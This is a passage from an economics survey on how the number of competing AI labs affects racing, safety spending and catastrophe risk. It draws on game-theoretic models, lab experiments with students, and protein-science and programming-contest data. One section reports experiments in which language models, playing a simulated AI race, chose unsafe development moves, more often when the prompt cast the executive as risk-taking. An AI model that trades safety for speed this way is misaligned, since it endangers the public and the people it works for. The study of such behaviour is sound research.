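The lab also gains in two ways. It gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r* (in this model *r* has nothing to do with decisiveness). It is also more likely to win the prize. With three labs and κ = 0.075, its chance rises by about 1.7 percentage points. How much this is worth depends on π, the prize's share of everything the labs could earn; the rest is business that each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or not. As a fraction of the lab's expected payoff,

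gain from finishing a month earlier = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

In equilibrium the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by *N* gives

*M* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle, because a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least that much. With three labs, *r* = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because the rule would reflect the whole danger and slowing every lab equally wouldn't change who wins.

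Adding labs raises both parts of the hurdle. Each lab accounts for a smaller share of the danger, so it ignores more of the harm its speed causes, and it has more rivals it could take the prize from. In the table, the prize is always worth three times as much as each lab's other business.

| Labs | Hurdle | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
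| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The fifth lab changes nothing because four labs already use all the computing power that safety research leaves them.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

These inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that three labs would use half their computing power for research, and chose the value of κ to produce that share. The model's only results are therefore the changes from the row for three labs.

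Those changes depend on other assumptions. If the prize made up a quarter of the labs' potential earnings instead of half, and κ stayed the same, three labs would use only 8% of their computing power for research, and the risk would be 49%. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ would make the labs choose 50%.

The prize accounts for most of the danger in the main scenario. Without it, three labs would use 0.33% of their computing power for research and the risk would be 12%, while a common rule would lower it to 6%. The prize matters less if the technology is less dangerous. Removing it closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule in the main scenario, but 69% when Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%. Both figures would be much lower if each lab took into account all the danger it creates, because the prize and the labs' disregard for some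 of that danger make each other worse.

The labs in the model have no reason to serve customers, since only what they own at the end of the takeoff counts. Labs that use 95% of their computing power for research serve nobody, although real developers need customers to help pay for their chips. The jump in research share from 50% to 95% when a fourth lab enters is therefore probably too large. The labs also cannot choose how much to devote to safety. If they could, they would move everything they use for customers into safety research.

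### What a new lab adds to the danger

In the main version of Gan's model, when a fourth lab enters, the danger from each of the other three falls by a quarter at any given pace, so four labs are exactly as dangerous as three working at the same speed. It is hard to see why a rival's entry would make a lab's own system safer. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of rivalry on behaviour, not to estimate what a real new lab would do.

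In an alternative version, each lab's hazard stays fixed at a given pace, and each new lab adds its own hazard to the total. A lab then ignores the same part of the danger however many rivals it has, so the number of rivals affects its pace only through the contest for the prize. When the prize is worth three times as much as a lab's other business, the contest part of the hurdle is highest with three labs, so adding a fourth makes the others slow down.

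A fourth lab would make the others speed up only if the prize were worth more than five times each lab's other business. Polborn's model has the same threshold for a fourth firm, except that it compares the prize with a firm's own loss. A lab's other business plays the same role as that loss because a catastrophe would destroy the business and no rival can win it.

The next table applies Gan's equations to this version.

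| Labs | Hurdle | Computing power used for research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | about 35% | about 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0% | about 43% | about 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | about 35% | about 87% |

Gan finds that total risk rises with each added lab from one to five, but notes that this result is specific to the numbers used. Each lab chooses the same pace whether there are two labs or five, but five labs together carry two and a half times the hazard of two. The first rival makes by far the most difference, because a lone lab has nobody to beat and can move more slowly.

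In both versions of the model, total risk rises as more labs enter, but the effect on each lab's recklessness differs. If newcomers add no danger, each lab speeds up as others enter until it has no more computing power to use. If newcomers do add danger, each lab starts to slow down after the third lab enters, but not by enough to offset the risk from the additional system.

### Decisiveness and restraint

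Making the contest less decisive reduces the risk about as much as removing a lab. Halving κ with three labs lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, compared with 53% for two labs at the original κ. The three labs then use 8% of their computing power for research, and the takeoff lasts 29.4 months. If κ is doubled instead, they use 95% of their computing power for research and the risk rises to 81%, the same as with four or five labs at the original κ. If customers could easily switch to a better model released later, an early lead would be less valuable and κ would be lower.

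Extra safety work has a similar effect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk with three labs would fall to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't also speed up by raising the share spent on research from 50% to 75%. Gan expects labs to respond in the same way to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

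The number of labs also affects whether the others slow down when one does. Its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But when there are many labs, each has a small chance of winning, and an increase brings that chance closer to one half, where a head start is worth most, which is a reason to speed up. If one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's other business. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much as the other business, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times.

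Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, when one firm makes a believable promise to slow down, its rivals slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, one lab does slow the others somewhat if it cuts back a lot. If one of three labs almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

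If all labs published every discovery immediately, the number of labs would not affect their pace. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make every lab's systems more dangerous, including its own. The labs would therefore slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs delay open-source releases and keep some research private, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

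Labs in Gan's model choose one pace for the whole takeoff, unlike the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which can change speed at any time.

### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

A lab with a finished system must decide when to release it. Under standard investment theory, as Tan summarises it, a firm should wait before taking an irreversible step that could go badly wrong, but waiting is worth less to a firm that fears coming second. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its AI immediately, or test it privately and decide in the second period. A release shows whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't.

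Suppose a safe system earns a firm with the whole market 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs that firm 1,000 in damages. Two firms that release together split both the profits and the damages. Each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and private tests detect every flaw. A firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market if its rival follows. The table shows each firm's average profit over the two periods.

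| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Firm releases now | 55.7 | 44.5 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release now and earn 44.5 each, although they would each earn 49.5 if both waited. A monopolist would wait, because it would earn 90 by waiting and 80 by releasing immediately. Adding one rival is therefore enough to cause a premature release.

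If the first firm kept only 60% of the market, both firms would wait as long as each expected the other to wait. But if either expected the other to go ahead, it would go ahead too. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

In one model, firms are more likely to release prematurely when their systems have similar flaws. A head start is valuable mainly if both systems turn out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe system would drop out anyway, and systems with similar flaws are more often both safe. Overlapping flaws lower aggregate risk if firms' behavior doesn't change, but in this model they also give firms a stronger reason to release before they finish testing.

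Rivalry can also make a firm wait longer than a monopolist would. Suppose now that both systems have the same flaws, the chance that they are unsafe is 12%, private tests detect a flaw only 60% of the time, and the first firm keeps 55% of the market. A monopolist would release immediately and make 56 on average, compared with 40 if it tested first. Two firms that both released immediately would make 28 each. But a firm that waited for its rival to release would make about 40, because it would learn from that release whether its own system was safe. The rival would make only about 16. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to release first, and in equilibrium one releases and the other waits.

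Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases its system at the right time for the public only if its liability reflects both the harm to society and the benefit to consumers. For example, if consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, and a catastrophe would cost society 10,000, the firm should be liable for 5,000. It may release too early if its liability is lower, or wait too long if it is higher.

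Their results depend on whether there are one or two firms, but they don't analyse three or more. A third firm would probably strengthen both the incentive to go first and the incentive to wait. If all three waited, each could expect a third of the market instead of half, so it would gain more by going first. But a firm that waited would have two rivals to learn from instead of one. The model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

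## Experiments: paid contests and simulated AI races

These models assume that rivals work out which choice serves them best. Economists can partly test this assumption by paying people to compete under the same formulas. The way a contest divides its prize affects people's choices, sometimes more than theory predicts. There is less evidence on the effect of adding rivals, and experiments cannot expose participants to a real disaster.

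### Effort under three prize rules

In theory, risk-neutral players put the same effort into a share contest as into a lottery contest. Cason and colleagues tested this in a 2020 study with 144 students at Purdue University. In each round, a computer paired the students at random, and each student chose an effort *e* between 0 and 100, at a cost of *e*²/100 experimental francs. A player's performance was this effort multiplied by a random factor, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in half the sessions and from 0 to 2 in the others. The prize was 100 francs, or $2.50. Everyone played 20 rounds under each of three rules: the best performer won the prize, a lottery decided who won it, or the two players shared it.

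| Prize rule | Luck factor | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted profit | Observed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | 0.5 to 1.5 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Lottery | 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Share | 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Best performer wins | 0 to 2 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
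| Share | 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

As predicted, effort was highest when the best performer won outright. But players put more effort into the lottery than into the share contest. In the sessions with less luck, each player spent an average of about 30 francs on effort in the lottery and about 23 in the share contest, compared with a theoretical prediction of 12 for both.

One reason may be that only a lottery has a winner. Cason and colleagues also held a contest for a prize of zero, and 58% of the students still paid something to win it. Those who paid more tended to put more effort into the other contests, and this link was nearly twice as strong in the lottery as in the share contest. Dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because cautious students put in less effort, especially in the lottery.

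If the heads of AI companies also want to win for its own sake, they may spend more on a race than the formulas for a shared market predict. But all these contests had two players, so they don't show whether this extra spending grows or shrinks as more rivals enter.

### Why shared prizes attract more entrants

An earlier experiment, *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010), let people decide whether to compete. Participants spent five minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. Of the 93 Purdue students who took part, 24 had no choice about competing, and their scores were recorded. The other 69 could earn $0.40 per correct answer or compete for $20 against the recorded scores of three earlier students. Before choosing, they saw how many problems each of these rivals had solved when paid per correct answer.

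Each student made three such choices for contests in which the best performer would take the whole $20, and three for contests in which the four contestants would share it in proportion to their correct answers. Some groups of rivals included a "superstar" who had solved about 22 problems, twice as many as a typical student.

| Rivals | Entered when the best performer won | Entered when the prize was shared |
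|---|---|---|
| Group with a superstar | 7% | 51% |
| Stronger group without a superstar | 25% | 43% |
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

Suppose a student expects to solve 12 problems and expects the three rivals to solve 34 between them, 22 of those by the superstar. The fixed rate pays the student $4.80. In the share contest, the student earns $5.22 for 12 of the 46 correct answers, so entering is slightly better. In a winner-take-all contest, the student gets nothing unless the superstar has a terrible round.

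The share contest attracted 129 entrants, compared with 85 for the single-winner contest, and they solved 1,509 problems, 40% more than the 1,077 solved in the single-winner contest. The prize rule did not significantly change individual performance, and strong students entered about as often under both rules. The extra output therefore came from weaker students who would otherwise have stayed out. Their entry lowered the average from 12.7 problems per entrant to 11.7.

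Sharing the prize moved work into the contest more than it created new work. Students who stayed out still solved problems for the fixed rate. Including those problems, students solved 2,580 with a shared prize and 2,517 with a single winner. Similarly, a shared AI market could attract firms that would otherwise have invested elsewhere.

How a market divides its rewards therefore partly determines how many rivals it has. The race model takes the number of teams as given, but these students show that sharing a prize can attract many more contestants when abilities differ widely.

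Each student faced exactly three rivals whose scores were already fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how entrants affect one another. It suggests, however, that people enter too readily. Cason and colleagues estimated that 36% of entries were mistakes, meaning the student could have expected to earn more at the fixed rate. Only 8.5% of decisions to stay out were mistakes.

### When the number of rivals changes

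In Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, entrants did compete with each other. The experiment put 216 students at Florida State University into fixed groups of six for about 40 rounds. In each round, a student could take a payment for staying out or enter a lottery contest for a prize of 120 points, worth $2. The payment was 6 points in half the groups and 48 in the others. At each payment level, entrants in half the groups learned how many rivals they had before deciding what to spend, while entrants in the other half never found out.

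In theory, announcing the number of rivals doesn't change average spending. An entrant who doesn't know the number should spend the average of the best amounts against each possible number, weighted by how likely each number is. The table compares this prediction with the last 15 rounds.

| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Average entrants out of six | Each entrant spends | Group spends |
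|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Predicted | 4.6 | 19.9 | 92 |
| 6 | Observed, announced | 3.4 | 35.4 | 122 |
| 6 | Observed, hidden | 2.9 | 44.6 | 128 |
| 48 | Predicted | 1.4 | 20.5 | 29 |
| 48 | Observed, announced | 2.2 | 45.7 | 102 |
| 48 | Observed, hidden | 2.2 | 28.9 | 62 |

More students entered when the payment for staying out was lower, as the theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Fewer students than predicted entered when the payment was 6, and more than predicted entered when it was 48. If firms behave similarly, a change in entry costs would affect the number of AI developers less than the formula √(*V*/*F*) implies.

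When students knew the number of entrants, groups with more entrants spent less per entrant, 35 instead of 46, but more in total. Both differences are in the direction contest theory predicts, but neither is statistically significant. When the number was hidden, groups with more entrants spent more per entrant, 45 instead of 29, and twice as much in total. Spending was probably lower where few people entered because a student who might be alone in the contest risked overspending on a prize that one point would have won. AI developers can see which rivals sell a model, but they may not know who else is training one.

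These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of contestants, because the groups also differed in what entrants gave up to compete. A better test is how spending changed from round to round as the announced number changed. In theory, each student should spend 30 against one rival and 16.7 against five. When the payment for staying out was 6, students overspent by at least as large a percentage in big groups as in small ones, and Boosey and colleagues note that earlier experiments found the same. If everyone spent one and a half times the theoretical amount, spending per student would fall from 45 with two contestants to 25 with six. Total spending would rise from 90 to 150, which is more than the prize.

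When the payment was 48, overspending fell rapidly as the number of entrants rose. This makes each student's spending fall faster than theory predicts, and the total rise more slowly. If overspending fell steeply enough, the total would stop rising. For example, two students who each spent twice the amount predicted for two entrants would spend 120 together, the same as six who each spent 1.2 times the amount predicted for six. Boosey and colleagues attribute the pattern to joy in winning combined with regret at having given up a good payment only to lose.

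Other experiments they review partly fit the theory. In their own 2017 study, chance decided how many people took part. Spending was mostly close to the predictions but well above them when there were many potential contestants and each was likely to compete, so people cut back less in large contests than the theory predicts. In 2003, Anderson and Stafford varied the number of potential contestants, the entry fee and the differences between contestants. Higher fees discouraged entry, and people overspent in every version. In a 2012 study by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, people entered one after another and could see who had already entered. Larger prizes attracted more entrants and more spending, but entry and spending were both higher than predicted for small prizes and lower than predicted for large ones.

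On balance, these studies support the prediction that industry spending rises with the number of firms. They give weaker support to the prediction that each firm spends less as rivals are added, and that support is weaker still when a firm can't see how many rivals it has.

### Gambling to come first

Contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how much to spend. A developer could spend the same budget on a reliable improvement to its current model or on an untested design that will probably disappoint but might be far better than anything else.

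In a share contest with *r* = 1, such a gamble lowers the firm's average share. Suppose a firm and its only rival each produce 100 units of capability, so each has half the market. If the firm gambles on an even chance of 50 or 150 units, its share will be either 33.3% or 60%, which averages 46.7%. Losing 50 units would lower its share by almost 17 percentage points, while gaining 50 would raise it by only 10. The gamble lowers the chance of winning a lottery contest in the same way.

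The gamble lowers the firm's average share by less when there are more rivals. Against four rivals that produce 100 units each, the firm's share is 20% if it plays safe and averages 19.2% if it gambles. In a more decisive market (*r* = 2), extra rivals can make the gamble worthwhile. It reduces the average share from 50% to 44.6% against one rival but raises it from 20% to 20.9% against four.

The number of rivals matters much more if the best performer takes everything and ties are broken at random. Against one rival that is certain to produce 100, the firm has an even chance of winning whether it also produces 100 or takes the gamble, so gambling doesn't improve its chances. Against four such rivals, the safe choice wins one time in five, while the gamble still wins half the time.

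The rivals can gamble as well. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, let each contestant choose any spread of results, provided that none is negative and the average stays at a fixed level µ. In equilibrium, the chance of winning must rise in proportion to the result, because otherwise somebody could gain by shifting their bets towards the results that paid best. If the best of *n* contestants wins everything, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a contestant's result is at most *x*, then

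*F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *x* / (*n*µ)

This is the same pattern as that of spending in an all-pay auction. The table shows what it implies when µ is 100.

| Contestants | Median result | Highest possible result | Average of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 133 |
| 3 | 75 | 300 | 180 |
| 5 | 31 | 500 | 278 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 526 |

With ten contestants, half of all results are almost worthless, but the best one is over five times the average. Most of that gap comes from contestants taking bigger gambles. If ten contestants took the same gambles as two contestants do, the best result would average only 182.

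The effect of adding contestants depends on how the contest divides the prize. If five contestants compete and all but the worst performer get equal prizes, nobody's result exceeds 125. Adding contestants also has a smaller effect if the number of prizes grows too. Contestants make somewhat riskier choices when twenty compete for ten prizes than when two compete for one, but the highest possible result stays the same.

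Fang and colleagues tested the theory with a graphical tool that let participants build their own distribution of results. When more contestants competed for the same number of prizes, participants chose wider spreads, with more poor results and a few very high ones. When prizes and contestants increased together, the researchers found no evidence of a wider spread, but results clustered more around a few values, as predicted. Prizes depended on rank, so the experiment doesn't test the calculations above for a market divided in proportion to capability.

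A failed gamble in these contests hurts only the gambler. Society may even gain, since it can use the best design and ignore the rest. Gambling becomes a safety problem if the designs contestants gamble on are also more likely to cause a disaster, as untested designs might be.

### Safe and unsafe moves with more than two teams

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development. They use evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more rather than calculate an equilibrium. Most of the analysis covers two teams, but a supplement extends it to any number *N*.

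An unsafe team works *s* times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. Suppose the prize is 100, *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 85%. A single unsafe team among safe ones finishes first and has a 15% chance of keeping the prize. Because it also finishes in two thirds of the time, Han and colleagues count its prize as worth 1.5 times as much, which gives an average of 22.5. If every team were safe, each would get 50 in a two-team race but only 20 in a five-team race, so a team gains by switching to unsafe work only in the larger race.

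To find out which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues add up what each earns across all possible mixes of teams. When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, a safe team earns something only if all the others are safe too, and it then gets 1/*N* of the prize. An unsafe team always gets a part, which is the whole prize if it is the only unsafe team, half if there are two, and so on. These parts add up to *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. Safety therefore spreads only if 1/*N* is more than *s*(1 − *p*)*H*, or

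*p* > 1 − 1/(*sNH*)

Safety is better for the teams as a group whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, regardless of the number of teams. The table uses *s* = 1.5.

| Teams | Safety is better for the group if the risk is above | Safety spreads if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between these two levels, every team would do better if all of them developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. Each new team widens this range. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. In the calculation, a safe team's share of the prize also shrinks as the field grows, while a lone unsafe team can still win all of it.

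These results don't change if safe teams also suffer from other teams' disasters, because a safe team that loses the race has hardly anything left to lose. The teams have no lives or other businesses at stake, like those in Armstrong and colleagues' model but unlike the firms in Polborn's.

The number of teams has a different effect when the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more. Suppose the teams share 6 per round, precautions cost each safe team 1 per round, and nobody checks for unsafe work. Teams that stay safe only as long as everyone else does can compete with unsafe teams if the risk of disaster is above 17%, however many teams there are. But the group earns more by staying safe only if the risk is above 33% with two teams or above 83% with five, because five safe teams have only 0.2 each left after paying for precautions. This comparison counts only the teams'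 own earnings, so a disaster that harmed the public could reverse the conclusion.

### People and language models in the same race

Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a two-player version of this race. A safe move adds 1 to a player's progress and an unsafe move adds 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, but may lose all the money earned in the race. The chance of losing it is the fraction of moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

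*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports that the 341 participants chose unsafe moves 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference. People were more likely to choose an unsafe move if they were behind or if their opponent had just chosen one. More rivals could therefore mean more unsafe moves, since up to four players can be behind in a five-player race, compared with one in a two-player race. Nobody has tested this on people in this game.

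Experiments with small stakes can show whether a change in the rules changes behaviour, because the experimenter can hold everything else fixed, but they reveal little about how much risk the head of an AI company would accept. A setback in this race harms nobody outside the laboratory, and the winner loses only the prize and the money earned along the way. In a nine-round race, those earnings total between 9 and 18 if both players make the same moves throughout, compared with a prize of 100. The race therefore resembles the case in Polborn's model in which a third firm makes the others more reckless. To test the opposite case, an experiment would have to make players lose far more in a disaster than they could win.

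Pham and colleagues also had language models play the race, with up to five players. They kept the prize and the risk rule but took the earnings per round from Han and colleagues' formula, which divides a fixed market among the players.

| Players | Each earns per round if all are safe | A lone unsafe player earns | Each earns if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
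| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.09 | 0.8 |

With four or more players, safe development costs more than it earns. The incentive to make an unsafe move while others play safe also grows with the number of players, mostly because of the final prize. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60% and the other players always choose safe moves. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of under 7%. This raises the player's average earnings from 59 to 103 in a two-player race and from 18 to 93 in a five-player race.

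The models' choices did not simply follow this incentive. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races in which three, four or five copies of the same small OpenAI model played each other. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. In separate two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves about 14% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55%. Adding a third player therefore seems to make the largest difference, but only for GPT-5.4-nano, and the two-player races were not matched to the larger ones.

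These differences can't be attributed to the number of players alone, because adding a player also changed the payoffs, as the table shows, and lengthened the instructions. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. GPT-5-nano made more unsafe moves in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), much as people do, but GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

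It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

The wording of the instructions affected the rate of unsafe moves far more than the number of rivals did. Going from three players to four raised the rate by about 11 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 3 for GPT-5.4-nano. In another set of races, Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge as either very cautious or very willing to take risks. The rate was higher with the risk-taking description, by 51 points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano.

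## Field evidence: scientific races, other industries and AI developers

Scientists who race to publish have more at stake than students in a laboratory game, and in structural biology outsiders can measure how carefully they worked. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this field, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient fitting give a more accurate structure, but they take time, and a rival may publish first.

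Journals require teams to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on standard measures of accuracy, such as the smallest detail the X-ray data can resolve. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so a team can't exaggerate the quality of its work.

### Speed and quality in protein research

Hill and Stein used what was already known about each protein, such as its type and the species it came from, to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. About 6% of the low-ranked structures were in a race, meaning that another team was working on the same protein at the same time. The share was almost four percentage points higher for high-ranked structures. Teams also finished the high-ranked structures two and a half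 months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, the best available guide to difficulty, in case important proteins are harder to work on. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared these results with those of publicly funded structural-genomics consortia, whose task is to map as many proteins as possible. The consortia publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their work also fell for high-ranked proteins, but by much less. The difference between the two groups implies that competition lowered the quality of high-ranked structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by about four months.

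The evidence is weaker for races that actually took place. Teams in a race finished five months sooner than other teams, but their work was of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that few of those rivals turn out to exist. They therefore also compared human proteins, which attract more rivals for medical reasons, with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were finished about two months sooner and were 0.2 standard deviations worse. Taken literally, these figures would mean that a race that was certain to happen lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either people who study human proteins fear many more rivals than they meet, or human proteins differ in some other way. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction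 of the effect than for its size.

Hill and Stein avoided this problem with a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each one that the chance of a rival was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, but an index of six precautions fell by only 3.4%, and the most substantial precautions, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by between 5% and 10%. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, the threat of a rival shortened the planned work in every field.

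AI developers face a similar choice between finishing sooner and checking more, often without knowing how far their rivals have got. But a poor protein structure does limited harm, and someone else can redo it. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A disaster caused by an AI system might be irreversible. The study also measures only whether a team has a rival, and the effect of a first rival is a poor guide to the effect of a fifth.

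### How much the runner-up keeps

Data from the same archive show that science is far from a winner-take-all race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which each team had deposited its structure before its rival's became public. Because the archive keeps deposits secret until about the time of publication, each team had finished its work without seeing the other's result.

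The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of the pair's total. By this measure, the race is much closer to a share contest than to a contest with a single prize. Reputation mattered as well as speed. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one received 65% of the citations, but an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than its losing rival. Similarly, a large AI company with many existing customers might release a new product second and still sell more than the company that released first.

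Scientists think losing a race is much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them about a hypothetical paper and compared their answers with the data.

| | Scientists' estimate | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after a team submits its paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Armstrong and colleagues' race model illustrates how much such a mistake might matter. If citations were all that counted, the enmity *e* would be 0.21 based on the data and 0.59 based on the scientists' beliefs. With five teams, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the model gives a 5% risk of disaster at the lower value and 66% at the higher one. Executives who wrongly believed that AI would have a single winner might take much larger risks than the real division of the market would justify.

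The 21% loss applies only to teams that had already finished. Teams that lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit one than teams that lost later. They often added more structures to the project, or more analysis of what the protein does. Teams that lost before submitting their paper to a top journal almost never published it in one. How much a team loses by coming second thus depends on how far behind it is, and the same is probably true for an AI developer that releases a similar model a week or a year after its rival.

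### Software contests with more or fewer rivals

Neither study of proteins varies the number of rivals beyond one. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) could do so because the programming platform TopCoder divided its contestants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but contestants competed mainly against the others in their room. The points on offer fell with every minute spent on a problem, so working faster could earn more, but it also risked errors, and a program that failed the final tests earned nothing.

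Some people who signed up didn't appear, so some rooms had 15 contestants and others had 20. The absentees didn't know the problems or their opponents in advance, so their absence was close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem, and adjusted for the contestants' past ratings. They had 9,661 observations, each covering one room and one problem.

Each additional rival lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from an average of 283. Going from 15 contestants to 20 would therefore lower the average by about 8% but raise the room's combined score by about 23%, because five more people would be working. Contest theory predicts changes in the same directions for spending, but of very different sizes. In the share contest with *r* = 1, going from 15 firms to 20 would lower each firm's spending by 24% and raise total spending by less than 2%. The comparison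 is loose because a score depends on skill as well as effort, and nobody in these contests could work for more than 75 minutes.

More rivals didn't lead to more careful work. The proportion of error-free programs fell by about 0.4 percentage points with each additional rival, although this estimate is less certain than the one for scores.

The effect on the best score in the room depended on the problem. Some problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and had a standard solution method. Others combined several fields, and it was harder to predict which approach would work or who would win.

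| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems that combine fields | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

Each additional contestant adds another attempt at the problem, which is worth more when nobody knows which approach is best. On problems that combined fields, this benefit outweighed the drop in each contestant's effort. Research on advanced AI probably resembles these problems more than the standard ones. If so, another developer could make the best available system more capable even if each developer worked less hard, and the most capable system may also be the most dangerous.

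Strong and weak contestants may respond differently to additional rivals. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. One explanation, from *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that extra entrants raise the best result a strong contestant can expect to face, so the contestant has to do more to win. Jensen's theorem about dominant firms also predicts that leaders and followers respond in opposite ways, but it requires the leader to have at least a 50% chance of winning. An average across all AI developers could hide such a difference, and the few leaders may account for most of the danger.

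These contests come closer to a true experiment than the other field studies. But they compare 15 rivals with 20, while the question for AI is more often whether there will be three large developers or four. And a faulty program hurt only the person who wrote it.

### Emissions tests that customers want to pass

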